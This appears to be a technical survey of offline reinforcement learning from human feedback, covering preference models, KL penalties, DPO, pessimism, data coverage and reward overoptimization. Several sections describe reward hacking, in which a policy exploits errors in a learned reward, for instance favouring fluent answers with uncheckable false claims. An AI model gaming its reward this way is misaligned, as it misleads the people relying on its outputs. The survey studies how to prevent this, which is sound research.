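# Pessimism and data coverage in offline reinforcement learning from human feedback: the theory and its assumptions

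## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that already writes fluently generates two answers to the same question, a person marks the better one, and the model is trained on many such comparisons. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning about choosing actions to collect reward. RLHF belongs to it because the comparisons stand in for a reward that nobody knows how to write down.

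In the offline version of the problem, all the comparisons are collected before training starts. Offline reinforcement learning is older than its use on language models. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by algorithms that learn from earlier data "without additional online data collection". The usual reason for wanting it comes from fields such as medicine and teaching. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that an algorithm experimenting on real patients or students can do harm, while logs of normal operations are readily available. However, an offline learner cannot test a guess by trying it. Much of the theory deals with this limitation, and its main remedy is pessimism, which means valuing each response near the low end of the range consistent with the data.

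### Prompts as contexts, responses as actions

Most of the theorems are stated for a contextual bandit, a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner observes a context, takes one action, receives a reward, and the episode ends. Here the context is a prompt x drawn from a fixed distribution ρ, and the action is an entire response a. The language model is a policy π, where π(a|x) is the probability of producing response a to prompt x.

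*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defends treating a language model's whole response as one action, even though the model builds it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The situation at each step is the tokens so far, and adding a token leads to the next situation with certainty, so the environment adds no randomness between the first token and the last. The set of actions stays finite, though it is combinatorially large.

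Treating a whole response as one step hides the difficulty of long sequences but does not remove it. In problems with many steps, a standard way to evaluate a new policy from old data is to reweight each logged outcome by how much more likely the new policy makes it. Jiang and Xie show that the error bound for this method contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With only one step, the exponent disappears from the formula, but the probability of a response is still a product of token probabilities, so a response the new policy favors can be very rare under the policy that produced the data. For example, a policy that doubles the probability of each of twenty tokens makes the whole response about a million times more likely.

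The data is a set of n records, each holding a prompt, two responses to it and a label for the response that the labeller preferred. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that both responses are sampled independently from the reference policy π_ref, the model before preference training. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) lets the responses come from any joint distribution and also covers rankings of more than two. Allowing any joint distribution is closer to practice, since developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from someone else's model.

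### From comparisons to a reward

To turn labels into numbers, the theory needs a model of how people choose. Nearly all the work starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes a single reward function r such that a labeller prefers a to b with probability

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons. A response whose reward is higher by 0.2 wins 55% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73%. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so even the best possible response loses to the worst one about a quarter of the time. The model also rules out cycles, in which people tend to prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. This is a substantive assumption about people, and Song and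 colleagues acknowledge that they adopt it for simplicity.

The learner then looks for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. Writing a⁺ for the preferred response in a record and a⁻ for the other, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

r̂ = the r in 𝓡 that maximizes Σ log σ(r(x,a⁺) − r(x,a⁻)),

where the sum runs over the n records and 𝓡 is the class of reward functions under consideration. This is logistic regression on differences of reward. In practice 𝓡 is a neural network, often a copy of the language model with a last layer that outputs a single number. Zhu and colleagues, like Xiong and colleagues, make the problem tractable by assuming that the reward is linear in known features of the prompt and response. Zhu and colleagues suggest thinking of these features as the output of the pre-trained model once its last layer is gone.

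Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the reward differences, and so the choice probabilities, unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that this constant does not affect which policy is optimal. Analysts can therefore fix it by convention, for instance by giving the reference policy an average reward of zero. Apart from the constant, how close r̂ comes to r depends on which responses appear in the data.

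### The KL penalty and the optimal policy

With an estimated reward in hand, the standard pipeline looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r̂(x,a)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation is over prompts from ρ and responses from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the same prompts and responses, of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref would rarely produce. The penalty strength β sets the exchange rate between reward and departure from the reference.

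Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the responses on which the reward estimate is accurate, and it prevents the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Xiong and colleagues add that, for example, a policy that only maximizes a "safety" reward tends to refuse to answer.

The usual optimizer is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts the policy towards the better ones. The KL term is an average over the policy's own responses, so evaluating it requires fresh samples. Song and colleagues therefore call PPO an online method. The term can be confusing, because no person judges the new responses, and their scores come from a reward that the learner fitted to the old comparisons.

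The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. With η = 1/β, define

Z = Σ π_ref(a) · exp(η r̂(a)), summing over all responses a, and

π_η(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(η r̂(a)) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one, so π_η is a genuine policy. Now put the reward inside the logarithm. The quantity r̂(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) equals β log Z − β log(π(a)/π_η(a)), and averaging over responses from π gives

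objective = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π_η).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is π_η and its value is β log Z. This policy is often written in the compact form π ∝ π_ref · exp(η r̂).

The formula describes a reweighting of the reference policy. Comparing two responses, their relative probability under the optimum is their relative probability under π_ref multiplied by exp(η(r̂(a) − r̂(b))). Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, which means η = 10, and there a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the relative probability by about 7.4. They use β = 0.5 for summarization, where the same advantage multiplies it by only 1.5. As η shrinks to zero the optimum returns to π_ref. As η grows without limit, all the probability goes to the response with the highest estimate among those that π_ref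 can produce at all. (Readers who go to the sources should check the notation, since Xiong and colleagues write η for the penalty strength itself.)

### Dropping the separate reward model

The closed form is no use for computing the policy directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

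r(x,a) = β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x),

where π is the policy that is optimal for r. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ( β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)) ).

The probability of each label now depends only on the policy and the reference. DPO adjusts the policy to maximize the likelihood of the observed labels, without a separate reward network or sampling during training. Each update raises the probability of a preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks incorrectly. The scaled log-ratio β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if π_ref gives every response some probability, then every reward function, up to the harmless constant, corresponds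 to exactly one policy, so this form loses no expressive power.

That result concerns what the two parameterizations can represent. DPO and PPO can still differ on finite data, and Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the data to cover more of the response space than PPO does.

### The suboptimality gap and the meaning of "offline"

Let J(π) be the true reward of a policy π, averaged over prompts and the policy's responses. The suboptimality gap of a learned policy π̂ relative to a comparator policy π is J(π) − J(π̂). Nobody can compute this gap in practice because the learner never observes the true reward r. Theorems bound the gap, typically with high probability over the random draw of the dataset, by a quantity that shrinks as n grows.

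When comparing bounds from different papers, it matters which comparator they use and whether the value includes the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues compare against the policy that gives the truly best response to every prompt, while Huang and colleagues allow any policy of interest. Both of those papers count only reward in the value. Xiong and colleagues and *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) subtract β · KL(π‖π_ref) from the value of each policy.

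In the offline setting, the learner can generate as many responses as it likes and score them all with r̂, but it cannot ask labellers to judge them. Many developers do collect new labels. Xiong and colleagues describe a weekly cycle in which companies deploy the newest model to paid workers and gather comparisons of its responses. The new labels then cover the responses the policy has moved towards, where the old labels are scarcest.

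### Three responses to one prompt

A small example shows what can go wrong without them. One prompt has three possible responses, and the learner has 10,000 labels on responses that the reference policy generated.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Labels (about) | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.899 | 8,990 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.001 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

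For simplicity, each label in this example is a noisy reading of a single response's reward, rather than a comparison between two responses as in RLHF. Each reading equals the true reward plus random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is the average of the readings. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* uses the same kind of label.

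The averages for A and B are then reliable, with standard errors of about 0.01 and 0.03. The average for C comes from ten readings and has a standard error of about 0.32. The estimate for C, 0.75, is 0.45 too high. An upward error at least that large occurs by chance about 8 times in 100, and nothing is wrong with the labellers or the fitting procedure.

Without a KL penalty, a greedy learner, which treats the estimates as exact, picks C. The estimated expected reward rises from 0.52 under the reference policy to 0.75, but the true expected reward falls from 0.52 to 0.30, the lowest value available. This combination of rising estimated reward and falling true reward is called overoptimization. The suboptimality gap against the comparator that always answers B is 0.4.

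It also matters whether a gap includes the penalty, because the penalty can change which policy is optimal. Counting reward alone, always answering B is optimal, with a value of 0.7. With the penalty included and β = 0.1, the same policy loses 0.23 for departing from the reference, which leaves a value of 0.47. The optimal policy is then a mixture that gives the weaker response A roughly 55% of the time and B 45%, with a value of 0.55. A theorem about the penalized gap therefore compares the learned policy with this mixture rather than with always answering B.

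More data would fix the problem in this example. With a million labels, C would have about a thousand, and an error of 0.4 would be almost impossible. But a language model has so many possible responses that some will always be as rare as C, and general results show that the learner can fail on some problems however large the dataset is. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, study the learner that picks the action with the highest average observed reward. For any dataset size from 500 up, they construct a problem in which more than 90% of the data is on the best action and this learner still has an expected gap of nearly 0.3. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons. On some problems the greedy learner's expected gap is at least 0.1 at every sample size above one, although a pessimistic learner's gap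 shrinks like 1/√n under the same assumption on the data.

The data in the example supported a better choice. The thousand labels on B make it nearly certain that B beats A, and a learner that distrusted the ten labels on C would have chosen B. The learner could not have known that C's estimate was misleading by chance, because an excellent response that the reference policy seldom produces would have left the same ten labels. What can a learner guarantee from such data, and compared with which policies?

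## Two reasons an optimized reward misleads: too little data and the wrong model

In the three-response example, the estimate for response C was too high because it was based on only ten labels. The estimate can also be too high with many labels. Suppose C is a fluent answer containing a false claim that labellers cannot check, so they rate it 0.75 on average although its true reward is still 0.3. Ten million labels would include about 10,000 on C, and their average would settle at 0.75 with a standard error of 0.01. A greedy learner would still choose C, and more labels of the same kind would not correct the error.

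Write r̄ for the reward function that the fitting procedure would approach with unlimited comparisons by the same labellers, on responses from the same source. For each response, and up to the harmless constant per prompt,

r̂ − r = (r̂ − r̄) + (r̄ − r).

The difference r̂ − r̄ is estimation error, which shrinks as labels accumulate on the relevant responses. The difference r̄ − r is misspecification, which remains however many such labels are collected. It arises when the class 𝓡 lacks the true reward, when people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, or when labellers reward something other than what the developer wants. Extra data may not help with a response that the source never produces either, but the absence of labels is visible in the data, whereas misspecification is not.

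The same split carries over to the suboptimality gap. Let Ĵ(π) be the average estimated reward of a policy π. For any comparator π,

J(π) − J(π̂) = [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

A greedy learner with no KL penalty picks π̂ to maximize Ĵ, so the middle bracket is at most zero. Inserting r̄ into the other two gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π[r̄ − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r̄] (estimation error)
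 + E_π[r − r̄] + E_π̂[r̄ − r] (misspecification).

Pessimism addresses estimation error. It lowers each estimate by a width meant to cover |r̂ − r̄|, and that width shrinks as labels arrive. In the altered example with 10,000 labels, subtracting two standard errors lowers C from 0.75 to about 0.12, and the learner safely chooses B. With ten million labels, the same rule leaves C at 0.73 and B at just under 0.70, so the learner chooses C, which it had avoided only because C was rare in the data.

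Theorems that allow a wrong model usually have bounds with one part for too little data and another for the wrong model. For example, *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021), which studies a learner that explores for itself, gives a bound with one term that falls like 1/√K, where K is the number of exploratory episodes, and an "irreducible" term that depends on how wrong the model is.

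### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Estimation error does more damage after optimization than its average size suggests. Suppose 1,000 responses all have a true reward of 0.5, and each gets an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 0.82 on average, and the learner will select that response because its reward is the most overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

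Real responses differ in quality, so selection also picks up some true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed. The expected true reward of a response with estimate r̂ is then

μ + (r̂ − μ) · Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(error)),

where μ is the average reward and the errors average zero. If both standard deviations are 0.1 and μ is 0.5, the best of 1,000 estimates is about 0.96 and the response behind it is worth about 0.73. Half of the apparent gain is luck. However, the true reward still rises whenever the estimate does, so harder optimization disappoints without doing harm.

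Choosing the response with the highest estimated reward can do harm when some responses have much less data than others. Suppose 900 common responses have a true reward of 0.7 and a standard error of 0.03, while 100 rare ones have a true reward of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.3. The highest estimate is about 0.80 among the common responses and about 1.25 among the rare ones. The greedy learner therefore almost always picks a rare response, whose true reward is 0.2 lower than that of nine in ten responses.

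Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n responses and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. They prove that as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The proof requires a bounded true reward and a method that shifts probability steadily towards higher-scored responses, so it also covers the KL-regularized optimum. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows the average true reward to rise steadily. Whether it eventually falls depends on the true reward of the top-scored responses.

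### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall on language models. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labelers. They always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one in each pair. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held out 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

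The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n curve therefore peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues guessed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b and a higher peak. More data also helped, but below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It did not raise the gold score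 attainable at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The design isolates the error between the proxy and its labeller. It excludes any gap between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation. It does not cleanly separate estimation error from misspecification. A proxy with 12 million parameters may be unable to represent a gold model with 6 billion, so some of its error might remain even with unlimited data. The labels also violate the Bradley–Terry model, because the response with the higher gold score always wins, however small the difference. The experiments varied data at fixed model size and model size at fixed data, but they did not reach the unlimited-data limit for any proxy.

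Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in a to independent noise, as in the formula above, and the fall governed by b to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, because that was true in its training data, and then reward length without limit. This interpretation is plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests it directly.

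### What later experiments added

The same kind of curve appears in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula has half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fits about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the curves is still uncertain.

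Retraining the proxy on fresh labels helps, up to a point. Assuming a and b stay constant, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a newly trained proxy in each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, but with diminishing gains from each round.

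The 2022 study left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tests this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grows roughly like √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Over this range, M rises 500-fold but √log M rises by only about 40%. The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root, because log M fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. The experiments add data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result describes the effect of covering more prompts more than the effect of collecting more comparisons per prompt.

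Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model in which the rewards of different responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation s. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the others beyond the average. If a response suits a given prompt with probability p, the learner is choosing among about 2pM informative candidates. Its gain over the base policy is then at most

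s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence. This ceiling holds for every algorithm, pessimistic ones included. It depends on the assumption that one response's label reveals nothing about another response, whereas a neural reward model generalizes between similar texts.

### When a KL penalty cannot contain the error

The KL penalty that developers rely on to keep the policy away from large reward errors can fail completely, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error, and examine how often extreme rewards occur under the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed, like a power law, if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

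If the learned reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy meets the target within the budget. The construction takes the responses that score above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds about c to the average reward, and its KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) ).

Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy draws 1% of its answers from the extreme group, and its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.15 nats (units based on natural logarithms). At t = 100,000, the divergence is below 0.003 nats. With a light tail such as P(U > t) = e^(−t), it stays near 10 nats at every large t, because the negative log-probability of the extreme group grows as fast as its reward. If the true utility V is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence approaches zero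 can do no better than the base model, whatever its learned reward.

This is an existence result. The constructed policies are only some of the many with high reward, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence. The construction also fails when the reward is bounded, so it falls outside the setting of most pessimism theorems, which assume rewards in a fixed interval. But clipping a reward to bound it can make it misspecified when extreme outcomes matter, as with a trading system's profits.

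Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty towards zero sends the true utility to infinity. The result depends heavily on independence, and an error that averages zero at every level of quality is not enough. Their counterexample gives V a standard normal distribution and adds noise only where V lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for higher and higher U then picks noisy, mediocre responses, and the average utility returns to zero.

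In tests on two open reward models, the scores of sampled text looked mostly light-tailed, although the result for one set of random inputs was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. Producing the best one they found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Independent light-tailed errors should not produce a decline, so the 2022 curves remain unexplained. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility depend on each other, so that features the reward model overrates also make answers worse.

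*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes that dependence by writing the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of a response and s is a spurious part. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies a response's probability by an exponential in both q and s. The distortion therefore depends on how s varies among equally acceptable responses, which can't be determined from the number of labels.

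### A small average error can hide a large loss

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. If the average squared error under the reference policy is ε², the error on a response with reference probability p can be as large as ε/√p, because that response contributes only p times its squared error to the average. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, a reward model that is wrong by a full point on 1 in 10,000 responses sampled from the reference policy, and exact on the rest, has a root-mean-square error of 0.01. A best-of-n search with n = 10,000 has about a 63% chance of sampling at least one of the misjudged responses. If it does and the model overrates them, the search returns one.

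If the reference policy is fixed and gives every response at least probability p_min, a greedy learner's gap is at most 2ε/√p_min, so a small enough error ε guarantees a small gap. But for any fixed error, however small, some reference policies allow a large gap. Language models are close to this second case. A 100-token answer whose tokens each had probability one half has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so guaranteeing a small gap would require an ε far below 10⁻¹⁵.

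A better algorithm cannot remove the problem entirely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound for any algorithm that can sample from the reference policy and query the learned reward. It measures coverage by the comparator policy's probability ratio to the reference policy, averaged over the comparator's responses. For any coverage level C between 16 and the largest that the reference policy allows, there is a pair of true and learned rewards, differing by a root-mean-square error of ε, for which the algorithm falls at least ¼·ε·√C short of a comparator with coverage at most C. If ε is 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.025 at C = 100 and 0.25 at C = 10,000.

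The bound is the same whether ε² comes from estimation error or misspecification. More labels reduce estimation error but not misspecification error, so a confidence width calculated from the number of labels will understate the error when the model is misspecified.

### Missing information or wasteful algorithms

Huang and colleagues, who introduced χ² preference optimization, ask whether overoptimization in the offline setting is information-theoretic, meaning the comparisons lack the information any learner would need to avoid it, or algorithmic, meaning existing methods make poor use of the information available. They argue that it is algorithmic, and support this with a method whose guarantee depends on how well the data covers the comparator policy alone. The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a policy class that contains the regularized optimum, so it doesn't address misspecification.

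The model of Aouad and colleagues separates the effects of too little data from those of a wrong model. Suppose the learner scores each response by its expected reward given the labels and the correct prior distribution. Then any policy's true reward equals, on average, the reward the learner predicts for it, so allowing a larger KL divergence never lowers the average true reward of the optimized policy. The gain levels off at a ceiling determined by M. In this model, missing information causes the ceiling, and any decline after a peak happens because the learner scores responses incorrectly.

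The informative experiment on real language models holds the labels fixed and changes the learner. Huang, Block and colleagues did something close to this on grade-school mathematics problems. With the same reward model and base models, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of their pessimistic alternative did not decline. The 2022 curves provide weaker evidence that the learner matters. Larger proxies reached higher peaks from the same 90,000 comparisons, but larger pre-trained models also start with more knowledge.

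If every learner falls short on the same labels, collecting more comparisons can identify the cause. If more comparisons of the original kind help, the cause is probably estimation error. If only comparisons of the optimized policy's own responses help, the original data lacked coverage. If neither helps, the reward class, the preference model or the labellers' judgement is at fault. This last case is easy to detect with a gold model, which provides the true reward. With human labels, detecting it requires a better judge than the original labellers, who would repeat their own mistakes.

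## What comparisons reveal about the reward, and how precisely

If labellers choose by the Bradley–Terry model and the class 𝓡 contains the true reward, a condition called realizability, there is no misspecification and the only error in r̂ is estimation error. Pessimistic methods use a known bound on this error as their error bar.

### Fitting the weights

Zhu and colleagues work with linear rewards, r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a). The feature vector φ(x,a) holds d known numbers that describe a prompt and a response, and θ holds d unknown weights, whose true values are θ*. For record i, let z_i be the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second, and let y_i be 1 if the labeller preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model y_i is 1 with probability σ(θ*·z_i), so the log-likelihood of the labels is

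ℓ(θ) = Σ [ y_i log σ(θ·z_i) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−θ·z_i) ].

The estimate θ̂ maximizes this function, which is concave and so has no false peaks.

Label noise shifts the peak of ℓ away from θ*, and the curvature of ℓ limits the shift. At θ*, the gradient of ℓ is Σ (y_i − σ(θ*·z_i)) z_i. Each term has mean zero, so the sum typically grows like √n. The curvature is Σ σ'(θ·z_i) z_i z_iᵀ, where σ'(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) is the slope of the logistic function, and it grows like n. The peak therefore moves by roughly √n/n = 1/√n.

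Zhu and colleagues make this precise. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C₀ · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

Σ_D is the data covariance of the feature differences, (1/n) Σ z_i z_iᵀ. The norm ‖u‖_A is √(uᵀAu), and I is the identity matrix. B is an upper limit on the length of θ, and C₀ is an unspecified numerical constant. The small number λ keeps the matrix invertible when the data has no comparisons in some direction. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps.

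With λ = 0, the square of the norm on the left is the average of ((θ̂ − θ*)·z_i)² over the n records. This is the mean squared error in the predicted reward difference between the two responses that the labeller compared. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

Because this error is an average over the compared pairs, it can be much larger for an unusual pair. For a new pair with feature difference z, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

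|(θ̂ − θ*)·z| ≤ ‖z‖_((Σ_D + λI)⁻¹) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ_D + λI).

The first factor, ‖z‖_((Σ_D + λI)⁻¹), is large when few comparisons resemble the new pair. If only 1% of the pairs differ in some feature, and those pairs differ by one unit in that feature alone, the error in its weight can be ten times the root-mean-square error over all the pairs. A learner that can still collect labels can request one for the pair with the largest factor.

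Zhu and colleagues simulated the four-response problem on which they prove that the greedy learner fails, using 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size. The estimate converged in the norm above, but the greedy policy's gap did not shrink towards zero. The gap did shrink when they subtracted the error bar before choosing a response (discussed in a later section).

### Why comparisons fix only differences

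The features of the responses may span directions that the differences between them do not. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0,1) or (0,−1), so the labels depend only on the second weight. The first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so no number of comparisons can determine it.

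An error bar on the reward of a single response is therefore useless here. With λ = 0.0001, the factor ‖φ‖_((Σ_D + λI)⁻¹) for the first response is about 100, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 0. Subtracting a reference vector v from every feature vector fixes this. If v is (1,0), the second response's features, then the first response's features become (0,1) and the factor falls to about 1. The subtraction shifts every reward by the same constant, so the differences between rewards don't change. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

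For general reward functions, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the average reward of a reference distribution, and recommends using the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons. The learner then estimates how much better a policy is than that data, which comparisons can reveal.

Comparisons can also fail to determine some reward differences. Suppose each response has its own feature, so that a label on one response carries no information about any other. Σ_D then describes a graph whose nodes are responses and whose edges are compared pairs. If the edges connect all the responses, the comparisons determine every reward difference. But if labellers compared only A with B and C with D, the data don't determine the difference between A and C. Preference datasets often have one pair per prompt, so they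 determine other differences only if the features, or a neural network, carry information across prompts and responses.

### The cost of a wide reward range

When one response is almost always preferred to another, the learner can infer which is better but very little about how much better. If one response has a reward 10 higher than another, it wins all but about one comparison in 22,000. A thousand comparisons would probably all go the same way, and that result would be almost equally likely if the gap were 12 or 15. Given that result, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap would be infinite without the limit B on the weights.

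The slope σ'(Δ) = 1/(2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)) measures how much information a label gives about a gap of Δ. When m is large, the standard error of a gap estimated from m comparisons of the same two responses is about 1/√(m·σ'(Δ)).

| True gap | Better response wins | Slope σ' | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
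| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

The constant γ in the bound is this slope at the largest gap that the reward class allows. If that gap is 2, γ = 0.105, and if it is 10, γ = 0.000045. The error bound is proportional to 1/γ, so it is about 2,300 times larger for the gap of 10, and guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about 5.3 million times as many comparisons. (Two rewards between −LB and LB, where L limits the length of φ, can differ by 2LB. Zhu and colleagues' theorem for rankings, which includes pairs as a special case, has 2LB in the exponent, but their lemma for pairs has LB.)

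The general bound overstates how many comparisons are needed. Zhu and colleagues also prove that with unlimited data the error follows a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the information in the labels. For large n, the mean squared error is therefore at most about d/(γn), with γ in place of γ². By that measure, the range of 10 needs 2,300 times as many comparisons as the range of 2. The general bound is looser because it combines the largest possible label noise, which occurs at even odds, with the smallest possible curvature, which occurs at lopsided odds, where the noise is also small. The number of comparisons needed still grows exponentially with the range.

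Many theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, which keeps 1/γ at about 5, but this range is too narrow to represent strong preferences. If labellers reject a garbled answer 99 times in 100, the range must be at least 4.6, and 1/γ is about 100. The range can also grow with the length of the task. Zhan and colleagues point out that when rewards add up over many steps, 1/γ can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They avoid this in a variant where labellers compare single actions, whose values usually differ by much less than total rewards do.

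Choosing a single response doesn't require knowing whether a reward gap is 8 or 10. The size of the gap matters more under a KL penalty, because the optimal policy depends on it through exp(η(r(a) − r(b))). It also matters more in a linear model, because the same weights determine comparisons between responses whose rewards are closer.

### Reward classes beyond linear ones

Zhan and colleagues extend the bound to any realizable class of rewards between 0 and r_max. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies

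E[ ( (r̂(a) − r̂(b)) − (r(a) − r(b)) )² ] ≤ c · κ² · log(𝓝/δ) / n,

where the average is over prompts and pairs from the source of the data, c is a numerical constant and κ = 1/γ for a range of r_max. The number 𝓝 measures the size of the class. For a finite class it can be the number of functions. For an infinite class it is the bracketing number, the number of pairs of lower and upper functions needed to enclose every preference model in the class with a gap of at most 1/n. For linear rewards, log 𝓝 is at most of order d·log(n) when the limits on features and weights are fixed, so the linear rate returns with an extra logarithm.

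Zhan and colleagues first bound the error in the predicted choice probabilities by c·log(𝓝/δ)/n, with another constant c. This bound contains no κ, so the comparisons reveal the choice probabilities accurately whatever the reward range. The exponential factor enters when they convert probabilities into rewards by dividing by the slope of the logistic function. Near even odds, an error of 0.00005 in a probability changes the reward gap by only 0.0002. But the same error changes the gap from 9.2 to 9.9 when it moves the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99995.

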